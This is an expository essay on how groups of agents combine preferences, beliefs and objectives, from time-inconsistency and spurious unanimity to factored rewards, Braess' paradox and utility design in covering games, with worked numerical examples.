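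Other ways of combining preferences have the same problem as sums. Jackson and Yariv proved that if members differ in patience, any collective utility function that respects unanimity and is time consistent must follow a single member. Majority votes on streams of consumption produce cycles unless the range of available streams is very narrow. In laboratory experiments where subjects chose for other people with different discount factors, three quarters of the subjects were biased towards the present, as Paula and Ivan are, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent. Differences in patience are probably common in families. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to survive about 50 per cent longer than he can.

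Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that a group can be time consistent without a dictator. In their view, Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency also demands time invariance, which means that the group ranks future prospects in the same way whatever the date. A group that gives up time invariance can stick to its plans by changing its members' weights over time. In year t, each member's weight must be proportional to

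aᵢ × βᵢᵗ

where aᵢ is the member's starting weight and βᵢ is the member's discount factor. By year ten Paula's weight is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, times Ivan's, and the pair waits for the 13 as planned.

Ivan had his way at the start, when the outcome mattered most to him, so Paula's growing influence does not make her a dictator. Millner and Heal show that the shifting weights are equivalent to giving each member a constant weight and counting utility over the whole period since the group began. They imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60 and receive equal shares. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A planner who gave their futures equal weight again at 70 would have a reason to take money from Bertha and give it to Ada, who has already enjoyed her share. Most people would probably side with Bertha. Time invariance may better describe decisions that pass from one generation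 to the next, because the people deciding later are not the people who made the plan.

### Bets

Members may also disagree about the facts. Hylland and Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that if a group combines its members' beliefs and utilities separately to form one expected-utility agent, it can't both satisfy the Pareto condition and avoid a dictator. Mongin proved a similar result in 1995. The conflict arises because members can want the same thing for contradictory reasons.

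Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a numerical version of the case of the two duellists. Each man values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. If each puts his own chance at 85 per cent, both expect to gain 0.1. But one of them will die, so their utilities will add up to −4. Mongin called this spurious unanimity, since the men agree to fight only because their disagreement about who will win offsets their disagreement about who should win.

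The restricted Pareto condition of Gilboa and colleagues applies only where the group's members agree on the probabilities. Surprisingly, this is enough to make the group's probabilities, like its utilities, a weighted sum of its members', even for events on which they disagree. The proof begins with an event that every member thinks has a chance of one half. Each member is indifferent between getting a prize if the event happens and getting the same prize if it doesn't, so the group must be indifferent too, which means it also puts the chance at one half. The rest of the proof extends this to other events, assuming that any event can be divided into less probable ones as finely as needed.

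*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* reports a related result for members who each consider a set of probability distributions, as cautious people may. It credits Danan and colleagues with showing in 2016 that a Pareto condition based on common tastes still makes the group add its members' utilities. The condition also requires every distribution the group considers to be a weighted average of distributions that its members consider.

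But members may agree on a probability only because each lacks information that the others have, as with the missing shipment. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the restricted condition then commits the group to a preference that all its members would abandon if they shared their information. Anyone who knows enough about the members' beliefs to apply the condition also knows enough to pool their information.

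Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different test. Besides unanimity, they require that a single set of probabilities could justify the preference for every member. They reason that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. In the bet on tomorrow's weather, where the winner gains 10 units and the loser loses 12, Mara needs the chance of rain to be above 6/11 and Jonas needs it to be below 5/11. No shared belief could justify the bet for both, so the group may refuse it.

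A group can instead keep the full Pareto condition and stop being an ordinary expected-utility agent. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, considered a machine that serves two people with different beliefs. If a policy can't be improved for one person without making things worse for the other, it maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own probabilities. After the machine makes an observation, only the part of the sum that concerns that observation still matters, and each person's weight in it is their starting weight multiplied by the probability they gave to the observation.

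Suppose Mara and Jonas start with equal weights, and every day Mara puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent and Jonas at 40 per cent. After one rainy day, Mara's weight is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times Jonas's. After ten rainy days in a row, it is about 58 times his. Both accept this arrangement in advance because each expects to predict better than the other and so gain influence.

Paula's weight grows in the same way under Millner and Heal's formula, with discount factors in place of probabilities. Jackson and Yariv note the analogy. Whether such a policy is good depends on whether a group should respect spurious unanimity. Critch's machine would accept the bet on the weather, although the bet is sure to leave Mara and Jonas worse off in total.

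### Agents made of agents

Arrow, List and Pettit, and the others proved theorems about particular kinds of inputs: rankings, judgments, discounted utilities and probabilities. Some AI researchers want one theory that covers any agent whose parts are also agents, but so far they have only a list of requirements and some sketches.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue with the AI model Claude, Jan Kulveit sets three requirements for a theory of agents made up of other agents. First, the theory must describe the whole and its parts as the same type of object. A model in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails this requirement, because a contract is not an agent. Second, the theory must be rich enough for real situations, such as a conflict between a company and its departments, or a whole that gains power at the expense of its parts. Third, its objects must have something like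 beliefs and goals. Kulveit has no settled test for when a collection of agents counts as an agent, but suggests asking whether attributing beliefs and desires to it helps predict its behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this approach the intentional stance, and it works better for a corporation than for a crowd of shoppers.

In Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit argues that existing theories capture only part of this. Social choice theory describes how members influence the whole, but has no easy way to express how the whole influences its members, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Market models include both directions of influence, since traders set prices and also respond to them. But traders in these models interact only by buying and selling, and allowing even a few private deals changes the results. Kulveit hopes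 for something like game theory, which gave precise meanings to words such as "cooperation" that people had long used informally, and calls the project "a bit of a moonshot".

The coalitional agency proposal describes an agent as a coalition of subagents that may lie to one another, and looks for procedures that reward honesty. The subagents form beliefs by trading in a prediction market, where those that predict well grow richer. Markets are less suitable for choosing actions, because a trader can profit by forecasting one part of a plan, but carrying out the plan requires control of all its parts. The subagents therefore bid in an auction for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward it earns, so a sensible subagent never bids more than it expects to collect. They vote on values, because no later event can show which values were correct.

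The suggested voting rule draws one ballot at random and follows it. The rule avoids Arrow's theorem because it produces a lottery instead of a ranking. It also encourages compromise. If, as trustees of their charity, Mara votes for the clinic and Jonas for the school, each has an expected utility of 5. If both vote for the well instead, Mara gets 7 and Jonas 6. But a voter who expects to bargain can gain by starting from an extreme position.

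The proposal includes an unproven conjecture that expected-utility agents bargaining over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like this combination of markets, auctions and votes. Critch's theorem gives some support to the part about markets, since Mara and Jonas stake their influence on their forecasts much as traders stake money.

Critics answer that agents who merge would want an arrangement that they couldn't all improve on. If they share the same beliefs and can use lotteries, any such arrangement maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, so the merged agent is an expected-utility agent, perhaps with a coin toss to settle ties. Defenders reply that the critics are assuming honest reporting and binding agreements. The critics are right about what ideal bargainers would agree to, and the defenders plausibly explain why real ones might not reach that agreement. Another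 objection is that the subagents could pick a leader at random and obey it from then on. Mara and Jonas would have a reason not to, because a random leader gives each of them an expected utility of 5, and both do better with the well.

A commenter on Kulveit's dialogue doubts that a single formal theory is the right aim, since economists and psychologists usually understand complex systems by combining tools that each cover one part. Kulveit replies that AI is different because people will need to specify how an AI system's values may change, and a mathematical specification would be more likely to hold up as systems become more intelligent.

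A toy model offered in response to Kulveit makes a small part of this question precise by counting an agent as having a goal if its choice is the single best one for some utility function and some beliefs. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose to toss. Tossing is the single best choice for a player who wants the two results to match and believes that the other player would thwart any fixed choice. Together, the two tosses produce each of the four combinations of heads and tails with equal probability. No utility function makes this lottery the single best choice for the pair, because at least one of the four combinations must be at least as good as their average, and the pair could have chosen it directly. The pair therefore has no goal in this sense, although each player does.

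## What objective should each member get so that pursuing it serves the group?

In that toy model, each player has a goal and the pair has none. A designer often starts instead with a goal G for the group and has to choose objectives for its members. If G is a sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, the obvious choice is to give each member its own term of the sum. A city that wants to minimise total travel time would then let each driver minimise their own, since the drivers' times add up to the total.

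This can make everyone worse off. The best-known example is Braess' paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002) gives a version in which six travellers go from town S to town D, either north through A or south through B. The roads from S to A and from B to D are narrow, and the delay on each is 10x, where x is the number of travellers on that road. The roads from A to D and from S to B are long but wide, and the delay on each is 50 + x. With three travellers on each route, everyone's total delay is 30 + 53 = 83.

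Now suppose the authorities build a road from A to B with a cost of 10 + x. A northern traveller who turns off at A and finishes the journey through B has a total cost of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 less than before. But this puts a fourth traveller on the road from B to D, so the cost for each southern traveller rises to 93. One of them can reduce this by 1 by taking the short cut as well. There are then two travellers on each of the three routes, everyone has a cost of 92, and nobody can do better by switching alone.

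The travellers' costs add up to the total at every stage, yet the total rises from 498 to 524 and then to 552. When members' objectives sum to G, any change that benefits every member must raise G. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, warn that a system can have this property and still quickly settle at a minimum of G. The property doesn't help here because each traveller chooses only their own route. The first to take the short cut lowers their own cost by 2 but raises the combined cost of the other five by 28.

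The paradox depends on how much traffic there is. For a lone traveller, the new road cuts travel time from 61 to 31. *D3C* (2020) says the paradox also occurs on real roads, and mentions that New York's mayor closed Broadway near Times Square in 2009 to relieve congestion.

A planner could tell people where to drive. *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment* (2025) describes a program that learned to recommend routes to the six travellers one at a time. After about 240 rounds of training, it settled on the arrangement with a total travel time of 498. But any traveller could ignore the advice and cut their own time from 83 to 81. *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (2025) makes the same point about data packets, which will not stay split three and three if each takes its quickest path.

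### Factored objectives

Wolpert and Tumer call individual objectives factored if a member's change of action raises its own score exactly when it raises G. If gᵢ is member i's objective, this means that

gᵢ(y) > gᵢ(x) if and only if G(y) > G(x)

for any two combinations of actions x and y that differ only in what member i does. The travellers' own costs fail this test, because taking the short cut improves one traveller's score and lowers G.

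When objectives are factored, a Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no member could raise G by changing only its own action. The combination with the highest G is always an equilibrium, but a group can get stuck at a worse one if G would rise only when two members changed their actions together.

The simplest factored objective is G itself, given to every member. The other standard choice is the member's marginal contribution, which is G as it is, minus G with that member's action removed. Wolpert and Tumer named this the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. The proof that it is factored takes three lines:

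1. Member i's marginal contribution is Mᵢ(x) = G(x) − G(x₋ᵢ), where x₋ᵢ is x with i's action removed.
2. If only i's action changes, from x to y, then x₋ᵢ and y₋ᵢ are the same, so Mᵢ(y) − Mᵢ(x) = G(y) − G(x).
3. Mᵢ therefore rises exactly when G rises.

On the road network, G is minus the total cost. The table shows what happens as travellers leave the short cut.

| Travellers (north, south, short cut) | Cost to each (north, south, short cut) | Total cost |
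|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 92, 92, 92 | 552 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 93, 82, 81 | 524 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 83, 83, – | 498 |

In the first row, a traveller on the short cut has a cost of 92 and adds 61 to the others' costs: 10 for each of the three others on each of the two narrow roads, and 1 for the other traveller on the new road. Without her the total would be 399 instead of 552, so her marginal contribution is −153. If she moves to the northern route, her own cost is 93 but she adds only 32 to the others' costs, so her contribution is −125. Her contribution rises by 28, the same amount by which the total cost falls.

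The last traveller on the short cut can then raise his contribution from −131 to −105 by moving to the southern route, although he will pay 83 instead of 81. The total is now 498. This arrangement is stable because anyone who returned to the short cut would lower their contribution to −131. It is also the only stable one, because moving anyone from the short cut to the less crowded of the other two routes always lowers the total.

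The first move leaves two people slightly worse off, since the other northern travellers' travel times rise from 92 to 93. Factored objectives allow this, as long as G rises.

A city can't assign drivers new objectives, but it can charge tolls, which Wolpert and Tumer treat as a special case of the same method. The toll should equal the cost a driver imposes on the others. With tolls, the short cut totals 153 (92 plus a toll of 61) and the northern route totals 125 (93 plus a toll of 32), so a driver will prefer the northern route.

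Marginal contributions do not generally add up to G. In the best arrangement they total six times −105, or −630, while G is −498. Each member can use them to see which action is better, but a rule such as the Shapley value, whose shares do add up, is more suitable for dividing a bill among the members.

### Why not give everyone G?

If six travellers who knew all the costs were each told to maximise G, they would reach the same arrangement. This objective works less well when members have to learn the effects of their actions from experience. Suppose a hundred people work in a warehouse, and G is the number of parcels they pack in a day. Each person's output varies independently, with a standard deviation of 10 parcels, so the total has a standard deviation of 100. Rosa tries two ways of packing, one of which is better by 5 parcels a day. If she sees only the total, she needs about 3,200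 days with each method before the expected gap between the averages is twice its standard error. If she sees her marginal contribution, which here is just her own output, she needs about 32 days with each method.

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, define the learnability of a member's objective as how much it changes when that member acts differently, divided by how much it changes when everyone else does. If G is the output of the American economy, the effect of one person in Peoria, Illinois, is hard to detect among the effects of everyone else. But the difference this person makes to G hardly depends on what somebody in Los Angeles is doing, so subtracting what G would be without this person from the actual G removes most of the noise.

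In *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert compare giving each member G to giving employees stock options. An employee with options gains when the company does, so the objective is factored. But options usually work better in small companies, because employees in a large one can hardly see how their work affects the share price.

An objective that depends only on a member's own action would be perfectly learnable, but in general it can't also be factored. For example, whether a traveller should take the northern route depends on who else is on it.

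### A bar and some routers

Wolpert, Tumer and others at NASA's Ames Research Center developed the method in the late 1990s and tested it in simulations. One test used the El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur devised in 1994. In the original problem, as *Shedding light on El Farol* describes it, 100 customers decide independently whether to go to a bar with 60 seats, and nobody enjoys the bar when it is crowded. If they all expect it to be quiet, they all go and it is crowded.

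In the version by Wolpert and colleagues, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights every week. A night with y visitors is worth y × e^(−y/6), which peaks at about 2.2 with six visitors. G is the sum of these values over the seven nights. Each agent keeps an estimate of its reward for every night, adjusts the estimate after each visit, and tends to pick the nights with the highest estimates. The researchers compared three kinds of reward.

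The first divided each night's value equally among its visitors, so that the agents' rewards summed to G. A visitor's share is then e^(−y/6), which is larger on quieter nights. Agents therefore kept moving to quieter nights until all seven were about equally overcrowded, with around 24 visitors each. In a typical run, G after 2,000 weeks was 3.25 with this reward, 6.01 when every agent received G as its reward, and 13.05 with marginal contributions. The last is close to the maximum, which has six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. An agent on the packed night adds practically nothing to G, but moving would make it the seventh visitor on a night that is best with six, and would lower G by about 0.03.

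Agents that received G eventually found the best arrangement, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents that received their marginal contributions. When only one night counted towards G, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as agents with marginal contributions. Marginal contributions also required less information, because each agent needed only the attendance on its own night.

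The result gives G a high value but is very bad for the 132 agents who attend on the packed night. If they were people, a bar owner who cared about their enjoyment would want a different G, perhaps one that let some of them stay at home. Objectives based on marginal contributions steer members towards whatever G rewards and can't correct a badly chosen G.

Data networks gave a more practical test. Routers commonly send each packet along the path with the least delay for that packet, like the selfish travellers. In *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, Wolpert, Tumer and Frank simulated two small networks under light, medium and heavy traffic. When routers had recent load data for the whole network, those whose objective was their marginal contribution reached the lowest possible delay, while shortest-path routing produced delays 12.5 per cent higher on average. This is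 the cleanest comparison because only the objective differed. Routers that had to estimate their marginal contributions from local observations still closed about 36 per cent of that gap.

Wolpert and Tumer's later experiments covered networks of five to eighteen routers, with and without extra links. In one small network, an added link raised the average cost per packet from 8.07 to 10.40 under shortest-path routing, but lowered it from 8.07 to 7.88 with marginal contributions. With the link, shortest-path routing therefore had a 32 per cent higher cost. The gap was wider for lighter traffic on the same network, at 8.35 against 5.93. When they simulated the network with the travellers' road costs, the added link raised the cost under the heaviest traffic from 72.00 to 87.37 with shortest-path routing, and from 72.25 to 73.41 with marginal contributions.

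The researchers' routers used a very crude learning method. To imitate a better one, the researchers let an exact calculation of marginal contributions make some of the decisions, with a setting of 0.5 on a scale from none to all. They stress that shortest-path routing had exact information about loads while their own routers had to learn, but this is only partly true because of that calculation. Without it, their routers did worse than shortest-path routing on the largest network. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the choice of objective than for the claim that routers could learn to pursue it from limited information.

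Tumer and colleagues found the same ranking of objectives when ten agents moved around a grid of 100 squares to collect tokens. Agents that maximised their own collections did worse than agents that moved at random, because they all went for the most valuable tokens. Agents given G as their objective improved slowly, while those given their marginal contribution did almost as well as possible. With 100 agents on a larger grid, learning from G was even harder.

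### What to put in the member's place

Removing a member's action is simple when the member is a car, but removing a goalkeeper from a soccer match could mean leaving the goal empty or sending on a substitute. The proof works for either baseline, and for any other that does not depend on what the goalkeeper does. But the choice affects learnability. If the baseline is an empty goal, almost any goalkeeper would get a high score, and that score would vary mainly with how often the other team shot.

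Under fairly mild assumptions, the baseline that removes the most noise is the average value of G over all the actions the member might have taken. Tumer and colleagues point out that this average is difficult to use because it depends on how likely the member is to take each action, which changes as soon as the member starts to pursue its new objective. In their grid experiment, they treated the four possible moves as equally likely, and the average did no better than simple removal.

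The average baseline did much better in a problem from Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. Each agent controls a faulty measuring device and decides whether to include it in a set, and the aim is for the errors in the set to cancel out. With 1,000 agents, the average baseline produced errors up to twenty times smaller than a simple search did. Extra devices offer more ways to cancel errors, but agents with the removal baseline gained little more from them than agents that chose at random.

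The best baseline may even be an action that nobody can take. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari simulated 100 people who each choose three of four music formats and are happier when their friends choose the same ones. Comparing each person's choice with using all four formats, which was not allowed, worked better than comparing it with using none, which is equivalent to removing the person. The researchers also had agents pack 20 items into as few bins as possible. When agents received their marginal contributions, 72 per cent of runs came within one bin of the best result, compared with none when every agent received G.

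Baselines of this kind don't help much when a task needs several members at once. If lifting a beam takes three people and only one turns up, removing that person changes nothing, so turning up scores no better than staying at home. Giving everyone G as their objective has the same defect. One remedy, called D++, measures how G would change if there were extra copies of the member, so the first person to arrive gets some credit for what three could do.

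### Estimating what would have happened

Computing a marginal contribution requires the value of G in a situation that did not occur. That value can be calculated for the road network, but in most real groups somebody has to estimate it, and the estimate can be poor even when it comes from a model that predicts G well.

Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, tested this with a simulated forest fire. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft, all controlled by learning programs, try to limit the burning on a 64-by-64-cell map. The simulator can return to any step and repeat it without one agent's firefighting, while keeping the random events that spread the fire the same. The difference in burning between the two runs is the agent's exact marginal contribution for that step. When the random events differed between the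 runs, the variance of the measured contributions was 934 times larger, and nearly half of them were negative, although firefighting in this simulator never makes a fire worse.

Moghaddasi trained teams with four kinds of reward, eight times each, and compared their burn scores, which measure how long the average cell burned. Teams whose members all received G scored 26.6 per cent. Rewarding members for treating cells on or next to the fire lowered the score to 24.7 per cent, and rewarding them for their exact marginal contributions lowered it to 20.9 per cent. When a trained model estimated the contributions instead, the score was 27.0 per cent, no better than with G.

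The models did well on the usual test, explaining more than 90 per cent of the variation in the team's results, but their estimates of what single actions contributed were 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. At each moment, such a model is trained only on what followed the action the agent took, so its estimates for the other 19 are guesses. Random changes in the fire affect the total far more than one crew's choice does, so a model can predict the total accurately and still misjudge the crew's contribution.

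This is a serious limitation because few groups can rerun their past. A company, for example, can't repeat last year without its marketing department. Teams of AI agents that work in text are an exception, because their work is easy to rerun with one agent missing. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a training method that uses such reruns.

### Effects that arrive later

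The three-line proof assumes that nothing else changes when one member acts differently. This rarely holds over time, because actions have consequences and other members respond to them. Tumer and colleagues give an example with two agents that can each make two moves along a row of squares. A token worth 10 lies two steps to the right of the first agent and one step to the left of the second. Another token, worth 5, lies two steps to the right of the second agent. If the second agent takes the 10, the first arrives too late and the total is 10. If the second agent goes for the 5 instead, the first gets the 10 and the total is 15.

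A reward that counted only the first step would give the second agent 10 for taking the nearer token. That agent's marginal contribution over both steps is 0, because the first agent would have collected that token anyway. Going for the other token contributes 5, so an agent that maximises its contribution over both steps makes the right choice.

Wolpert and Tumer show that the same problem can arise in a network with only one sender. The sender transmits one packet at a time over link A or link B. The cost of link A is the square of its share of the last 1,000 packets, and the cost of link B is simply its share. If every packet takes the link with the lower current cost, about 62 per cent go over A, and the average cost is at least 0.380. If the sender keeps A's share near 55 per cent, the average is at most 0.371. Each packet that takes the lower-cost link raises that link's cost for the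 packets that follow.

Setting to zero both the action and everything it affects later, called its effect set, keeps objectives factored over time. Nothing that remains depends on the action, so the proof works as before. The resulting history may be one that could never have happened, which is convenient because nobody has to work out how events would have unfolded without the member.

The designer still has to know what belongs in the effect set. If it leaves out something important, the objectives are no longer factored, and if it includes too much, the noise returns. In the routing experiments, Wolpert and Tumer made a rough guess, treating all the traffic bound for the same destination as one effect set and ignoring the effects on later waves of traffic.

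Moghaddasi used an even shorter horizon. The exact contributions in the fire simulation cover a single step, so a crew that clears a strip of ground gets no credit for the fire that the strip stops later. In one fire that Moghaddasi had selected in advance, the ground crews trained on these contributions stayed at the fire's edge and mostly sprayed water, which has an immediate benefit. They put the fire out, while the teams trained on the other rewards shown for that fire did not. We don't know whether they would have done even better by clearing more ground, because Moghaddasi has not yet trained teams on contributions that cover several steps.

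## How far short of the collective goal can well-designed individual objectives fall?

Even with factored objectives, a group can get stuck at an equilibrium that only a joint change would improve.

Covering problems are a simple example. Each agent chooses a site to cover, and G is the total value of the covered sites. A site counts once however many agents cover it, just as a second drone over the same stretch of a wildfire adds no new information. Suppose agent 1 can cover site A or site B, each worth 1, and agent 2 can cover site A or an empty site worth 0.

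| Agent 1, agent 2 | G | Marginal contributions | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, empty site | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A, A | 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| B, empty site | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B, A | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the agents maximise their marginal contributions, they can get stuck in the first row. Agent 1 contributes 1 on either A or B, so it has no reason to move, and agent 2 would add nothing by joining it on A. Giving both agents G as their objective doesn't help, because G stays at 1 if only one of them moves.

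The problem can arise even without a tie. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (Konda, Chandan and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which A is worth slightly more than B and the third site is worth slightly more than nothing. If the values are 1.01, 1 and 0.01, agent 1 strictly prefers A, and agent 2 then strictly prefers the nearly worthless site. Their total is 1.02, when it could have been 2.01.

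The price of anarchy is the value of G at the worst equilibrium divided by its best possible value, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. With marginal contributions, the price of anarchy in the table is 1/2. The price of stability is 1, because the best arrangement is also an equilibrium. Designers often have to choose objectives before they know the sites, so they look for a guarantee, which is the lowest price of anarchy a rule can produce across all problems of a given kind. *Distributed Welfare Games* (Marden and Wierman, 2013) studies this task, known as utility design, with covering as one of its examples.

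The agents get stuck because they are playing a potential game, a type that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1996. In such a game, whenever one agent alone changes its action, a single function called the potential changes by the same amount as that agent's score. (A looser definition requires only that the two move in the same direction.) With marginal contributions, G is a potential, as proved earlier. If agents take turns making changes that raise their own scores, the potential rises every time. Because there are only finitely many combinations of actions, the agents must eventually stop, and they do so at the first Nash equilibrium they reach, which may be a bad one.

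### Equal shares

Another rule divides each site's value equally among the agents that cover it. Agent 2 then gains 1/2 by joining agent 1 on A. This halves agent 1's reward, so agent 1 moves to B. The total rises to 2, and this is the only stable arrangement.

In covering problems, an agent's equal share is its Shapley value, its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the agents could arrive. The first agent to reach a site contributes the site's whole value, and later ones contribute nothing. Each of j agents is equally likely to be first, so each contributes 1/j of the value on average. Marden and Roughgarden, in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, note that Shapley values often make good objectives because the resulting games tend to have equilibria close to the best outcome. According to Gopalakrishnan (2013), weighted versions of the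 Shapley value are the only rules that share out the full value and guarantee an equilibrium in every game of this type.

Splitting a site's value equally among the agents that cover it can produce a lower total than rewarding each agent for its marginal contribution. Suppose agent 2 can cover only site A, worth 1, and agent 1 can cover either A or site B, worth 0.4. With equal shares, agent 1 gets 0.5 from A and 0.4 from B, so both agents cover A and the total is 1. With marginal contributions, agent 1 would get nothing from A because agent 2 already covers it, so agent 1 would cover B and the total would be 1.4.

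Equal shares also produce a potential game, but its potential is not G. A site of value v with j agents on it adds v × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j) to the potential, because the last agent to arrive gets v/j. The potential is 1.5 with both agents on A and 1.4 with agent 1 on the other site. The agents are maximising a function that counts a second visit to A as worth 0.5, although that visit adds nothing to G.

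### Better worst cases, worse best cases

Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable. They considered rules that credit an agent with a fraction of its site's value, where the fraction depends only on how many agents are there and never rises as the site gets more crowded. Marginal contribution is the only such rule that always makes the best arrangement an equilibrium, but its worst equilibrium can achieve as little as half of the best possible value. The most that any such rule can guarantee at its worst equilibrium is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value. Under a rule that achieves this guarantee, even the best equilibrium may reach only 63 per cent.

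By their formula, a compromise rule that guarantees 60 per cent at the worst equilibrium can guarantee at most 75 per cent at the best one. This rule gives each agent a third of a site's value when two share it, and nothing when more do.

Gairing found the rule with the 63 per cent guarantee in 2009. The table gives the fraction that each agent receives when at most ten agents can reach any one site.

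| Agents on the site | Marginal contribution | Gairing's rule | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.418 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.254 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.139 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.1 |

Gairing's rule gives agent 2 a large enough reward to leave the empty site and join A, so the pair is no longer stuck. But it also gives agent 1 a reward of 0.418 for sharing A, so agent 1 still leaves the site worth 0.4 uncovered. Any reward for sharing a site will sometimes draw an agent away from a site that nobody else can cover.

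A central planner using a fast algorithm can't improve on the 63 per cent guarantee unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Agents that pursue their own objectives can therefore match the planner's guarantee, provided they have time to reach an equilibrium.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the conflict disappears if the agents know slightly more. An agent that takes over another agent's site may free that agent to cover a new one, directly or through a chain of such moves. Suppose each agent knows the value of the best uncovered site it could bring into use this way. If it can cover a site at least as valuable itself, its reward is its marginal contribution. Otherwise, its reward follows Gairing's rule. Agent 2, on the empty site, is then rewarded for joining A, because this frees agent 1 to cover B. Agent 1 gets no reward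 for sharing A when it could cover the 0.4 site itself. With this rule, the best arrangement is always an equilibrium, and no equilibrium falls below 63 per cent.

### Finding the best rewards

Gairing's rule applies only to covering problems. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) presents a method that works whenever the value of a site depends only on how many agents choose it. Let w(j) be the value of a site with j agents, relative to its value with one, and let f(j) be the reward each of those agents receives, on the same scale. In a covering problem, w(j) is 1 for every j ≥ 1.

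The method compares an equilibrium with the best arrangement, one site at a time. Suppose a agents choose the site only at the equilibrium, b agents choose it only in the best arrangement, and x agents choose it in both. The designer looks for the rewards that allow the smallest number μ for which

w(b + x) + a × f(a + x) − b × f(a + x + 1) ≤ μ × w(a + x)

holds for every possible a, b and x. The first term is the site's value in the best arrangement. The next two are what the a agents would give up by leaving, minus what each of the b agents would gain by joining on its own.

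When we multiply each inequality by the value of its site and add them all up, the two middle terms become the total that the agents would lose if each, acting alone, switched to its part in the best arrangement. At an equilibrium nobody gains by switching alone, so this total can't be negative. The best possible G is therefore at most μ times G at the equilibrium, which guarantees a ratio of at least 1/μ.

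With two agents, the earlier examples are enough to find the best rule. Set f(1) to 1. When the agents are stuck, agent 1 covers A at the equilibrium and agent 2 covers it in the best arrangement, so a = 1, b = 1 and x = 0, and μ must be at least 2 − f(2). When both agents share A but only agent 2 should be there, a = 1, b = 0 and x = 1, and μ must be at least 1 + f(2). The smallest μ that meets both bounds is 3/2, at f(2) = 1/2. Equal shares are therefore the best rule for two agents, with a guarantee of 2/3.

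As the number of agents grows, equal shares reward them too much for staying at the same site. Suppose ten agents share a site worth 1, and nine of them could each cover a different site worth 0.1. Each agent already receives 0.1, so none gains by leaving, and the total can stay at 1 when 1.9 is possible. With more agents, the guaranteed fraction of the best possible total falls towards 1/2.

The inequalities are linear in the unknown rewards and μ, so a computer can solve them by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. For n agents there are n + 1 unknowns and about 2n² inequalities. Paccagnan and colleagues proved that the calculated guarantee is exact, meaning that for any rule some problem has an equilibrium as bad as the guarantee allows.

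They also found that smoothness, an older method of proving such guarantees, is misleading here. It favors rules whose rewards add up to G, though a designer of robots doesn't need them to, and it never yields a guarantee above 1/2 for covering problems.

### Diminishing and increasing returns

In many problems a second agent adds something, but less than the first. Suppose each search team sent to a valley has a probability of 0.5 of finding a missing hiker, independently of the others. Two teams then find the hiker with probability 0.75, and three with probability 0.875. Curvature measures how much returns diminish. It is 1 minus the ratio of what the last agent adds to what the first adds, so for three teams it is 1 − 0.125/0.5 = 0.75. It would be 0 if every team added the same amount, and it is 1 in covering problems.

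Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021) proved in *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* that the best objectives guarantee 1 − c/e when the curvature is at most c, which is about 72 per cent for the search teams. Their proof splits any pattern of diminishing returns into simple patterns, in which every agent up to some number k adds the same amount and every later one adds a smaller fixed amount. They found the best rewards for each simple pattern and combined them in the same proportions as the patterns. The combined rule does at least as well as the guarantee for the worst simple pattern, where k = 1.

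The guarantees are much weaker when members' efforts reinforce one another. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Distributed resource allocation through utility design*, showed that the best possible guarantee is then n/w(n), where n agents working together produce w(n) times as much as one agent alone. Suppose j agents on a site produce j² units, and each of ten agents can work either at its own site or at a shared one. They produce 10 units if they all work alone and 100 if they all work together, so the guarantee is only 10 per cent. No choice of rewards can improve it, because an agent that moves to the empty shared site is still alone and gets the same reward as before.

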